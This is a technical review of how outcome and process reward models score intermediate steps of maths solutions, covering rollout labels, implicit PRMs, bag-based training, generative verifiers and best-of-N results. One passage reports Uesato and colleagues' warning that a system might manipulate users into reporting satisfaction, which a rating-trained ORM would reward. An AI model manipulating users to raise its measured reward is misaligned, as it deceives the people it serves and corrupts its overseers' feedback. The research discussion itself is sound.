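| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% | 14.1% |
| Five examples, RL on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% | 23.5% |
| Five examples, RL on final answers | ORM | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% | 16.6% |
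| Five examples, RL with an ORM | ORM | 5.5% | 2.6–8.4% | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions, RL on final answers | ORM | 3.7% | 0.5–6.9% | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions, RL with an ORM | ORM | 3.4% | 0.0–6.8% | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions, RL with a PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 0.5–7.1% | 12.9% |

Using the ORM to choose solutions cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. The ranges overlap, but both ends fell, from 4.8% to 0.6% when both raters had to find the error and from 18.0% to 8.3% when one was enough. The trace error with the ORM also covers more problems, because more answers were right, and the extra problems were probably harder. This would tend to raise the trace error, so the comparison may understate the ORM's benefit.

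The solvers that began with five examples provide a second test. When RL used only final answers, trace error was 12.4%, even after the ORM chose among the solutions. Trace error was 5.5% when the ORM also selected the training traces. The answer checker and the ORM depend on the same final answers, so the ORM must have learned something about the steps that the checker's results alone don't contain.

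Uesato and colleagues summarise that RL directly on final answers achieved a trace error of 12.4% at best, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. The 12.4% applies only to solvers that hadn't trained on human-written steps. A solver that had trained on them stayed at 3.7% after RL on final answers, with the ORM choosing its solutions. Figures between 3.4% and 4.4% are too close to rank. Each comes from 200 traces with right answers, so one percentage point is two traces, and the raters agreed only modestly about which traces were sound (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much more about where failed traces went wrong.

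Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that checking the written steps is easier for the model than computing the answer internally. They warn that the explanation depends on this being so for GSM8K, and on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers there. The second condition fails for multiple-choice questions, and for Olympiad mathematics when annotators count missing justifications as errors. Uesato and colleagues also note that outside mathematics, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when a system manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. An ORM trained on user ratings would then learn to give the manipulation high scores.

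An ORM that gives the cleanest finished solution a high score may still score partial solutions poorly. When Uesato and colleagues used the models to choose among candidate next steps instead of finished solutions, final-answer errors rose by about 1 percentage point with the PRM and about 3 with the ORM. They attribute most of the increase to the solver, which often made the same mistake in all 96 continuations. This was an informal check, but the larger increase with the ORM suggests that its scores for partial solutions were less reliable than the PRM's.

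### Small verifiers and high scores for wrong steps

Chen and colleagues trained much weaker models, with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, over several rounds. In each round, they trained a verifier on new traces from the solver, then used the verifier's scores to help train the next solver. They compared an ORM retrained this way with their own verifier. To train their own, they found the step where the score fell most, sampled continuations from just before and after it to check whether it was the first error, and corrected the training labels accordingly.

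The verifiers were tested on solutions to GSM8K problems and to MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with GPT-4o labeling the first wrong step. The ORM's step accuracy rose at first and then declined over further rounds. The paper's own verifier improved from round to round and often beat the ORM, especially on code.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a widening gap between solver and verifier when nothing corrects the step labels. The test may also have contributed, because its traces came from the solvers before the later rounds, while the ORM kept training on traces from newer solvers. Havrilla and colleagues had already found that an ORM does worse on a solver it wasn't trained on. But the other verifier was tested on the same fixed set of traces and didn't decline.

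The test was also easier for the ORM than real traces would be. After GPT-4o had labelled the solutions, Chen and colleagues removed those with a right answer and a wrong step, along with those whose labels seemed unreliable. None of the remaining 3,786 mathematical and 1,499 programming traces resembled trace C, so the outcome label could be wrong only about sound steps before the first error.

In their case study, the ORM was too optimistic. The first error in a failed GSM8K solution by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was in the second step, and the ORM gave high scores to that step and every later one. Self-correction can't explain these scores, because the solution ended with a wrong answer, and an ideal ORM would have scored it 0 at the end. The ORM must have failed to detect the mistake or its consequences. This single example was chosen to show the advantage of another verifier,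 so it proves that uniformly high scores can occur but not that they are common.

Small models struggle to locate errors even with better labels. In the third round, 51% to 55% of the steps that Chen and colleagues' own verifier picked in GSM8K traces failed the check by sampled continuations, depending on the model.

### Which designs go with noise, flat scores or partial signal

How much an outcome-trained model's scores vary depends most on its training design, then on the solver and the task, so nearly uniform scores are not the general rule.

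| What the scores do | Training | Task and models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump about, with little or no information | Last token only | Preference data, models up to 32B | Nikulkov |
| Vary erratically | Last token only | GSM8K and MATH, 7B model | Nath and colleagues |
| Separate sound from flawed steps fairly well | Every step | GSM8K, 70B model | Uesato and colleagues |
| Separate them, but flag many sound steps | Every step | GSM8K, 7B and 13B models | Havrilla and colleagues |
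| Stay high after an error | Every step | GSM8K, 1B model, one trace | Chen and colleagues |
| Find many errors in easy problems and few in hard ones | Last token plus extra terms, on final-answer data | ProcessBench, 8B model | Nikulkov |

If a model is trained only on the last token, its mid-solution scores are better described as "noisy" than "uniform". Training gave these scores no target, so they shouldn't count as evidence about what a model can learn from final-answer labels. This also limits what we can conclude from Nikulkov's 50% figure about ORMs in the original sense.

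On grade-school arithmetic, the scores of outcome-trained models usually give a partial signal of intermediate errors if training covers every step. Most errors in these problems lead to a wrong answer, and the models are good enough to detect them. The signal is weaker on problems the solver usually fails, because the scores are low throughout, and in very small verifiers, which may not detect errors at all.

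The case for near-uniform scores is strongest for a solver like DeepSeek-R1, which recovers from inserted errors so often that even an ideal ORM would have little difference to detect. None of these experiments trained an ORM on traces from such a solver.

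## Getting step-level information out of final-answer labels

An answer checker returns one verdict per finished trace, but developers can run it on as many traces as their budget allows. With unlimited traces, they could learn the value of every prefix under a given solver, but nothing else about the steps. These labels alone therefore can't expose an error that leaves the value unchanged. A plain ORM learns even less, because most long prefixes appear only once in its training data. Researchers have tried to do better by collecting more verdicts or by changing the formula that relates step scores to the verdict.

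### Sampling continuations from every step

The most direct method is to measure the value. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut a trace off after each step and have a model, which they call the completer, write *N* rollouts from there. If *k* of them reach the known answer, the step gets one of two labels:

soft label = *k*/*N*

hard label = 1 if *k* ≥ 1, and 0 if *k* = 0.

A PRM then trains on these labels as it would on human labels. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They trained on the hard labels, which follow the same rule as the labels for Havrilla and colleagues' stepwise ORM. The method needs no annotators, but it takes a lot of computing. If the average solution had six steps, these 440,000 solutions would take about 21 million rollouts.

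Suppose the rollouts for trace B, the pencil solution with a subtraction error at step 2, give the following results. The true values are from the earlier example with 100 traces.

| Prefix of trace B | True value | Right answers in 8 rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

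The soft label after step 1 differs from the true value by 0.08, well within its standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33/8) = 0.17. Six successes in eight rollouts give a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.97 for the value. The hard label wrongly marks step 2 as correct because one rollout by chance made a second mistake that cancelled the first, so the labels put the first error at step 3. With a true value of 1/30, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds 1 − (29/30)⁸ = 24% of the time.

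The chance of a labeling mistake grows with the length of the trace. If the first error is at step 6 and each step gets eight rollouts, hard labels locate the error only when each of the five sound steps has at least one success and the sixth has none. The chance of this is 66% for a solver that succeeds 90% of the time from a sound prefix and 5% from a flawed one. It is only 14% for a weak solver with rates of 15% and 5%, because all eight rollouts can fail at any of the five sound steps. With a solver that repairs its mistakes and succeeds 75% of the time from a flawed prefix, the labels would almost never locate the error correctly.

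More rollouts make a sound step less likely to be labelled incorrect, but they also give a flawed step more chances to be labelled correct. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four rollouts. Accuracy declined with more rollouts, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels, although verifiers trained on hard or soft labels performed about equally well. The rollout labels were also much worse when the completer hadn't trained on the questions in the test. They may therefore be least reliable on new, difficult problems, where developers would most want them.

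The case study comes from a Hungarian school exam. An arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The sum of the first six terms is 108 + 15*d*, where *d* is the difference between terms. An ORM selected a solution that gives this sum as 90 + 15*d*. The rollout-trained PRM scored that step 0.53 and later ones 0.38, and selected a solution with the right answer. But that solution, as printed, gives the sum as 108 + 30*d*, and the PRM scored this step 0.85. The error can be harmless because the same sum appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. If continuations from the step still reach the right answer, rollout labeling will mark it as correct.

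### How rollout labels compare with other step labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of step labels and tested them on ProcessBench. They also tested a plain ORM, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which normally gives one score to a whole response. To get step scores from it, they had it score each prefix of the response separately. The table gives F1 scores.

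| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
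| Whole responses (72B ORM) | – | 43.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |

Rollout labels gave the best result on grade-school problems and the worst on Olympiad problems. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, used as a judge, labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the PRM trained on its labels did about twice as well on the two hardest subsets, so the solutions don't explain the poor Olympiad result. The judge read each step and could use its own mathematical knowledge, whereas rollout labels depend only on the completer's ability to finish the solution.

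The two rollout-trained PRMs also failed in different ways. On Omni-MATH, the one trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of sound solutions but located only 4% of errors. The other passed 54% of sound solutions and located 12% of errors.

Solutions with a right answer but a wrong step are especially hard for these models. In ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located 3.8% of such errors, averaged over the four subsets. On Omni-MATH, it found about 3 of 259. The PRM trained on human labels averaged 38.2%.

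The plain ORM's average of 38.9 is strong evidence that outcome-trained scores are not always uniform. It beat both rollout-trained PRMs on the two hardest subsets, but it was about ten times their size. Its weakness was false alarms, as it passed only 46% to 58% of sound solutions, depending on the subset. One likely reason is that a model trained on complete solutions gives low scores to correct but unfinished ones.

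Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to improve rollout labels. Requiring more than one success out of eight made the PRM worse, and stricter requirements made it worse still. The PRM improved when they kept only the solutions on which the rollouts and the judge agreed about the location of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better than soft ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to correct steps on hard problems getting low soft labels. The improvement comes partly from the judge, which supplied information that the answer checker doesn't have.

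Zhang and colleagues also found that several existing PRMs, including one trained on rollout labels and two implicit PRMs, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. They conclude that tuning for best-of-N has made such models judge answers instead of steps. But a model that estimates value should often score the final step lowest even without such tuning, because the value of a failed trace reaches zero at its end.

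### Reading step scores from a likelihood ratio

An *implicit PRM* avoids rollouts by using two language models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of one model, freeze one as the reference and train the other on whole solutions with outcome labels. If π(*y*) and π₀(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to solution *y*, the outcome reward is

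*r*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where β is a constant. Training with cross-entropy makes σ(*r*) predict whether the answer is right. A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum, *r* = *r*₁ + … + *r*_T. The score for step *t* is

*r*ₜ = β log[π(step *t* | earlier text)/π₀(step *t* | earlier text)].

A step scores below zero if outcome training has made it less likely. This decomposition is exact, but it doesn't guarantee that bad steps get the low scores. Within a trace, the derivative of the loss with respect to each *r*ₜ is the same, σ(*r*) − *z*. Training therefore pushes down the score of every step in a failed trace equally, and the model can learn to separate good steps from bad ones only because good steps also appear in successful traces.

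The size of β makes it easy to spread the penalty across all the tokens in a solution. With β = 0.05, lowering σ(*r*) from 0.5 to 0.1 requires *r* = −2.2. Over a 100-token solution, the trained model can reach this value by cutting every token's probability by 36%, without identifying any mistake.

The running total of the step scores is also a kind of value. Summing over everything the reference model might write after prefix *h*ₜ gives

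*r*₁ + … + *r*ₜ = β log E₀[exp(*r*(*y*)/β) | *h*ₜ].

With a small β, the best continuations dominate this average. Suppose one continuation in 100 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get −1. The ordinary average is −0.98, but the running total is 0.77. The running total, like a hard rollout label, can therefore be high for a prefix from which the solver almost always fails.

The measured failures also include many false alarms. In a comparison on Math-Shepherd's traces, a 7B implicit PRM averaged an F1 of 32.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Despite its higher average, the implicit PRM accepted only 26% of correct solutions on Omni-MATH, while the other PRM accepted 91%. The implicit PRM located 24% of the errors there, compared with 4% for the other.

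### Treating a failed trace as a bag

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, where they propose *learnable credit assignment*. They assume that a trace with a wrong answer contains at least one error, though the label doesn't show where. Machine-learning researchers call learning from such labels *multiple-instance learning*. They use it, for example, when a label shows that a microscope slide contains an abnormality but not where. The labelled whole is a *bag* and its parts are *instances*.

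Here the trace is the bag and its prefixes are the instances. The model estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the prefix ending at step *t* contains an error, so high scores are bad. It then combines the estimates into a prediction that the final answer is wrong:

*P* = Σₜ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ/α).

Training compares only *P* with the outcome label. The temperature α sets how strongly the prefixes with the highest estimates influence *P*. As α approaches zero, *P* approaches the maximum of the estimates, and as α grows, it approaches their average.

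One error is enough to make a trace wrong, which is a reason to take the maximum over prefix scores. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the model gave scores near zero to every early prefix of a failed trace and a high score only at the end. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone. Its F1 on ProcessBench's MATH subset rose during training and then collapsed. This is the clearest published case of nearly uniform intermediate scores, and it resulted from a loss that did not require accurate scores for early steps.

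In the main experiments α is 1, which is much closer to averaging than the phrase "weakest link" suggests. Since every *p*ₜ lies between 0 and 1, no prefix can have more than *e* ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. If a ten-step trace goes wrong at the last step and the model estimates every prefix perfectly, *P* is 0.23, and the loss will push up the scores of the nine sound prefixes to bring *P* closer to 1. With α = 0.2, *P* would be 0.94 in the same case.

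Jia and colleagues prove that perfect estimates uniquely minimise the expected loss when α is small enough. Their proof assumes that a flawed trace always gets the label "wrong", and that any sound prefix appears at most *M* times as often in flawed traces as in sound ones. The second assumption means that the solver must succeed from every sound prefix at least 1/(1 + *M*) of the time.

Under those assumptions, an ideal ORM would also find the errors, because its score would be exactly 0 for every flawed prefix and at least 1/(1 + *M*) for every sound one. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the new loss can recover information an ideal ORM would miss. Any advantage of the new loss has to come from learning better from limited data.

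The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores for 7B models trained on Math-Shepherd's traces. PQM also uses rollout labels, but to learn a ranking of the steps.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rollout labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Learnable credit assignment | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

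The new method has the best average, but PQM does better on both Olympiad-level subsets. Jia and colleagues chose α by trying 20 values on ProcessBench's MATH subset, so the method's score on that subset may be slightly inflated. Without that subset, its lead over PQM shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.0. The lead is larger with a 3B model, where the method averaged 37.6 and the implicit PRM came second with 30.9. Jia and colleagues didn't include a plain ORM trained on the same traces, so the gain from the bag formulation is unknown. Nikulkov's 8B model, trained on final answers with different data, averaged 44.9.

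A second experiment better shows what trace-level labels permit. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 traces from PRM800K and labelled each by whether the annotators had found any error in it, discarding the error's location. A 4B model trained on these labels with α = 0.2 averaged 64.3, close to the average for a version trained on the full step labels. In one sample solution, the third of four steps multiplies 6 by 518,400 and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The model's error estimates were 0.14 and 0.07 for the first two steps and 0.99 for each of the last two.

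A single label per trace can thus be enough to learn where errors are. But this label meant "contains an error" and was assigned by people who had read the steps. Final-answer labels also mark traces as correct when their errors didn't affect the answer. To test the effect of such mislabeling, Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the correct traces with flawed ones labeled "correct", and the average fell by only 2.4 points, to 61.9. In ProcessBench, however, just over half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contained a wrong step, well above the 20% maximum they tested.

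Solvers that correct themselves pose a similar problem, because a solver can make an error, fix it, and then reach the right answer by sound reasoning. Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted steps before scoring the rest. They describe this as a conceptual extension and report no experiment on it.

### Scoring the chance of a first error

*Conditional reward modelling*, the method in *Linking Process to Outcome*, also assumes that one error can spoil a trace. Let *h*ₜ be the probability that the solver enters a "wrong state" at step *t*, given that it hasn't done so before. A wrong state is one from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. The probability of still being on course after *t* steps is

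*S*ₜ = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₜ).

For trace B, a model might estimate *h* as 0.05, 0.9 and 0.2, which makes *S* 0.95, 0.095 and 0.076. The reward for each step is log(1 − *h*ₜ), which gives −0.05, −2.3 and −0.2, so the step with the subtraction error gets most of the total penalty. The last *S* is the predicted chance that the final answer is right. Unlike an ORM's score, *S* can never rise, so the model cannot represent a solver recovering from a mistake.

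With outcome labels alone, the loss is −log *S*_T for a right answer and −log(1 − *S*_T) for a wrong one. Neither term determines which step was bad. In a three-step trace, *h* values of (0, 0.9, 0), (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.54, 0.54, 0.54) all make *S*_T about 0.1, so they give practically the same loss. Only comparisons with other traces can identify the bad step, as with an ORM.

The full method adds a term that rewards the model for placing the first error at the right step. The error locations come from Math-Shepherd's step labels, which ultimately depend on final answers but still require rollouts. Without this term, a 3B model's best-of-8 accuracy on 500 MATH problems was 47.0%, below the 51.6% of a plain ORM. Accuracy rose to 52.4% with 10% of the locations and 53.0% with all of them. With 128 candidates, accuracy was 38.2% without locations, 56.6% with all of them and 49.2% for the ORM.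 These figures measure how well the model chooses solutions, not how well it locates errors, but they suggest that linking step scores to the outcome by a formula isn't enough.

The paper's case study of volatile ORM scores plots each model's score by step for two Math-Shepherd validation traces and marks the first step labeled as an error. The ORM's scores fluctuate regardless of whether the steps are labeled correct. The new model's scores stay high until the first error, then drop immediately and remain low. PQM can give a high score even after a fatal error.

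Two chosen traces can't show how common the pattern is, and the test favours the new model because it was trained on step labels from the same dataset. The paper also describes ORMs as giving feedback at the final step, so its own ORM may never have been trained to score earlier steps.

### Verifiers that write out a check

The models so far turn a prefix directly into a number. A *generative verifier* is a language model that first writes out a check of the solution and then gives its verdict. In the method of *Generative Verifiers* (2025), the score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct. The verifier can write *K* different checks and average the result:

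score = (1/*K*) Σₖ P(Yes | problem, solution, check *k*).

A verifier that writes out a check can redo a calculation before judging it, while a model that scores each step in a single pass has less opportunity to do so. If the verifier checks the solution line by line, it can also identify the first wrong step. Developers can train such a verifier with final-answer labels by sampling many checks and keeping those whose verdict matches the label.

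But this filter depends only on the verdict, so it brings back the problem of right answers reached through wrong steps. Because the verdict is either yes or no, a worthless check will match the label about half the time when right and wrong solutions are equally common. At that rate, if 40% of the sampled checks were sound and 95% of those reached the right verdict, 44% of the checks that survived the filter would be unsound. The filter would also discard a check that correctly identifies an error in trace C, because the answer checker had approved the trace.

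General-purpose language models can write checks without this training, but their results vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench comparison, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5, while Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger model specialised in mathematics, averaged 45.5. On GSM8K, two smaller models failed in opposite ways. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 6% of sound solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed all of them but located only 8% of errors.

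A written check may also be a justification for a verdict the model had already reached. In a 2026 experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, models that could locate an error unaided often passed the same solution when told that its wrong answer was correct. A supplied verdict can therefore determine the check, but the experiment doesn't establish how often models reach their own verdict before they start to write.

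### What the labels permit in theory

Lightman and colleagues argue that outcome labels make credit assignment harder, which suggests that learning from them should take far more data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) disputes this. It considers reinforcement learning from a fixed set of traces, where each step earns some reward. The learner sees the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision. The paper proves that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as the number of steps grows, provided that the data has good enough *coverage*.

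Coverage compares how often a candidate solver would take a particular step in a particular state with how often that step appears in the data there. If the solver would take it 10% of the time and it makes up 5% of the data at that point, the ratio is 2. The theorem requires this ratio to stay below some constant *C* for every state and step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that this step-level coverage is enough for outcome supervision, because two reward functions whose totals agree on the data must also nearly agree on the totals for any solver that the data covers. The traditional worry was that outcome supervision needs coverage of whole traces. If a solver were twice as likely as the data to make each of 20 choices, the ratio for the whole trace would be 2²⁰, or about a million.

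This result is substantial when different traces pass through the same states, as when a robot reaches the same room by several routes. It is weaker for text. If the state is everything written so far, the state before the last step contains nearly the whole trace, so covering every state is as hard as covering every trace, and *C* could be enormous. Process supervision has the same coverage requirement, so its comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but the comparison doesn't show that either can learn from a realistic amount of data. A language model may do better than the coverage ratio suggests by treating similar prefixes alike.

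The theorem also concerns learning a good solver, which doesn't require accurate error locations. For example, one reward scheme could deduct a point at the first error, while another deducts the same point at the last step if there was an error anywhere before it. Every trace gets the same total under both, so a solver trained on either has the same goal, and we can't distinguish the schemes with any amount of outcome data. But only the first scheme shows where the error is. The model trained with the maximum learned something very like the second.

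A further result of theirs explains why rollouts are still useful for training. They prove that a solver's *advantage*, which is the change in value caused by a step, can serve as a process reward. In the notation used earlier, the changes along a trace add up to

(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V*_T − *V*_{T−1}) = *z* − *V*₀.

Since *V*₀ depends only on the problem, maximising the sum of these rewards is the same as maximising the chance of a right answer. This holds even if a step with a large negative reward is valid but leads to a point from which the solver is unlikely to reach the right answer.

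## Choosing among finished solutions and searching over partial ones

An ORM that can't distinguish sound steps from flawed ones may still be good at choosing among finished solutions, since that requires only an accurate score for each complete solution. Finding the step where a solution went wrong requires accurate scores at intermediate steps, and so does search, in which a program scores partial solutions and discards the weak ones before the solver finishes them.

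### When weak step scores do harm

Suppose a solver has written the first three steps of four solutions to a six-step problem. Candidate 1 has no errors so far, and the solver would reach the right answer from there 60% of the time. The other three contain an error at step 3, from which the solver would recover only 10% of the time. The ORM hasn't learned to detect this error, so its average scores for the two kinds of prefix are nearly equal. Individual scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, slightly less than the measured errors of trained ORMs on GSM8K. The last two columns show one way the solutions might end.

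| Candidate | Solver's chance after step 3 | ORM's average score after step 3 | ORM's score at the end | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.91 | Right |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.08 | Wrong |

A developer who lets the solver finish all four solutions and takes the one with the highest score gets the right answer. If the developer instead keeps only the two highest-scoring prefixes after step 3, and the ORM's errors follow a normal distribution, candidate 1 will be discarded about 47% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing two at random.

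Suppose the solver finishes four solutions whether or not it prunes, and the final scores always pick out a right answer if there is one. Without pruning, at least one solution is right 1 − 0.4 × 0.9³ = 71% of the time. With pruning, the solver finishes each of the two surviving prefixes twice. That succeeds 87% of the time if candidate 1 survives and 34% if it doesn't, for an average of 62%. So pruning with this ORM lowers the success rate from 71% to 62%, while a model that always kept candidate 1 would raise it to 87%.

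If all four prefixes had given the solver the same chance of reaching a correct answer, pruning would have done no harm, because the solver writes new continuations from whichever prefixes survive. Nearly equal scores do harm only when the true values differ. If the solver repairs almost all of its errors, the values hardly differ, so a better model would help little. Pessimism is also less of a problem in search than in locating errors. Lowering every score by the same amount can push sound steps below a threshold, but it leaves the ranking unchanged.

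### Best-of-N on MATH

The best-known comparison of ORMs and PRMs tested only the choice among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned both models from the base GPT-4 model, sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and checked how often each model's top-ranked solution had the right answer. They computed the PRM's score for a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step was correct. Three other ways of combining the step scores gave results within a point.

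The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of samples. The PRM was ahead at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's choices got slightly worse as more samples were drawn, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores too highly.

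Lightman and colleagues also tested the models on 234 questions from recent AP exams, which are American tests for advanced secondary-school pupils, and from the AMC, a mathematics competition. The models chose among 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
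| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead came entirely from the AMC. Each AP exam has few questions, but the pattern suggests that the ORM's final score was also less reliable on problems unlike those it was trained on.

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two models had very different training data. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which has 75,000 solutions, most of them chosen because they were convincing but wrong. Lightman and colleagues later estimated that choosing solutions this way makes step labels about 2.6 times as efficient. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem. This set was about ten times as large as PRM800K and shared no solutions with it.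 Adding the PRM800K solutions to the ORM's data didn't help. Some of the ORM's "correct" labels were also wrong, because they came from an answer checker.

A second experiment controlled for both problems. Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models, whose pretraining had used about 200 times less compute, on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label:

- **Step labels.** The large PRM judged each step, up to the first one it rejected. It rejected a step if it saw more than a 20% chance that the step was bad.
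- **Outcome labels from the large PRM.** A solution was "correct" if the large PRM rejected none of its steps.
- **Outcome labels from the answer checker.** A solution was "correct" if its final answer was right.

At every training size from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, the models trained on step labels were clearly the best at choosing among 500 solutions. Models trained on the large PRM's outcome labels came second, and those trained on the answer checker's labels came last. The large PRM's outcome labels are derived from its step labels, so the gap between first and second place measures how much it helps to know where the error is. The gap between second and third probably comes mostly from right answers reached through wrong steps. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the fairer baseline, because they think MATH overstates how much such answers matter in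 other domains.

This is good evidence that step labels help a model choose finished solutions. But step labels also pass on more of the large PRM's information about mathematics, which a developer with only an answer checker wouldn't have. The trend across dataset sizes suggests that a few step labels help about as much as many outcome labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found the two methods similar on GSM8K. Neither experiment used the ORM's scores in the middle of a solution, so the PRM's advantage isn't evidence that those scores are uniform.

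### Fourteen subjects beyond competition mathematics

The PRM's advantage largely disappeared when researchers moved from competition problems to a wider range of subjects. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four verifiers trained from the same base models: an ORM and a PRM that output scores directly, and a generative version of each that writes out a check before scoring.

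Lee and colleagues first tested the verifiers in mathematics, training them on PRM800K. They labelled a solution "correct" for the ORMs only if human annotators had accepted every step, which excluded solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The direct PRM still beat the direct ORM at choosing among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The smaller direct ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers did better than the direct ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

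The second test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, health, history and engineering. The training set had 84,098 solutions that Llama 3.1 8B generated for 5,750 questions. The direct ORM did about as well as the direct PRM, the generative PRM did poorly, and the generative ORM did best overall. The ranking was similar for solutions from four other solvers. Lee and colleagues ran this part of the study only once because they had limited computing resources.

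The ORMs in this test learned only from whether final answers were right, so a lucky guess was labeled the same as a sound solution. A solver that guesses among ten options is right 10% of the time. If 40% of solutions were sound, with 95% of those right, and the other 60% were guesses, about 14% of the right answers would be guesses. The ORM matched the PRM even with this kind of label noise.

One reason Lee and colleagues give is that the PRM's labels were noisy too. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label the steps because human experts in 14 subjects would have been expensive. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the direct PRM deteriorated quickly. The labelling prompt was another problem because it gave Llama the correct answer and told it to reject any step that contradicted that answer or was hard to verify, so the step labels partly repeated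 the outcome label. Yeadon and colleagues' physics experiment suggests that supplying the correct answer does little to expose errors in solutions that reach it.

The generative PRM tolerated random label noise in mathematics, but on MMLU-Pro its training data underrepresented long solutions. Filtering kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error, and checks of long solutions rarely passed. This left 94,156 checks, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, and they came from much shorter solutions than those in the test.

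The other reason is length. A PRM usually combines its step scores by taking the lowest or multiplying them, so one false alarm can sink a sound solution. If a PRM wrongly rejected 2% of sound steps independently, it would reject 18% of sound ten-step solutions and 64% of sound 50-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for multiplied scores. The errors in the logarithms of the step scores add up, so over *T* steps

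expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2γ)*T*,

where σ² is the least variance that each step contributes and γ limits how far the errors can cancel out.

They contrast this with an ORM, whose error has a bound that doesn't depend on *T*. But they derive this bound by assuming that the variance of the ORM's error stays below a constant at every length, which is most of what they set out to show. For an ORM too, a longer solution contains more text to misinterpret.

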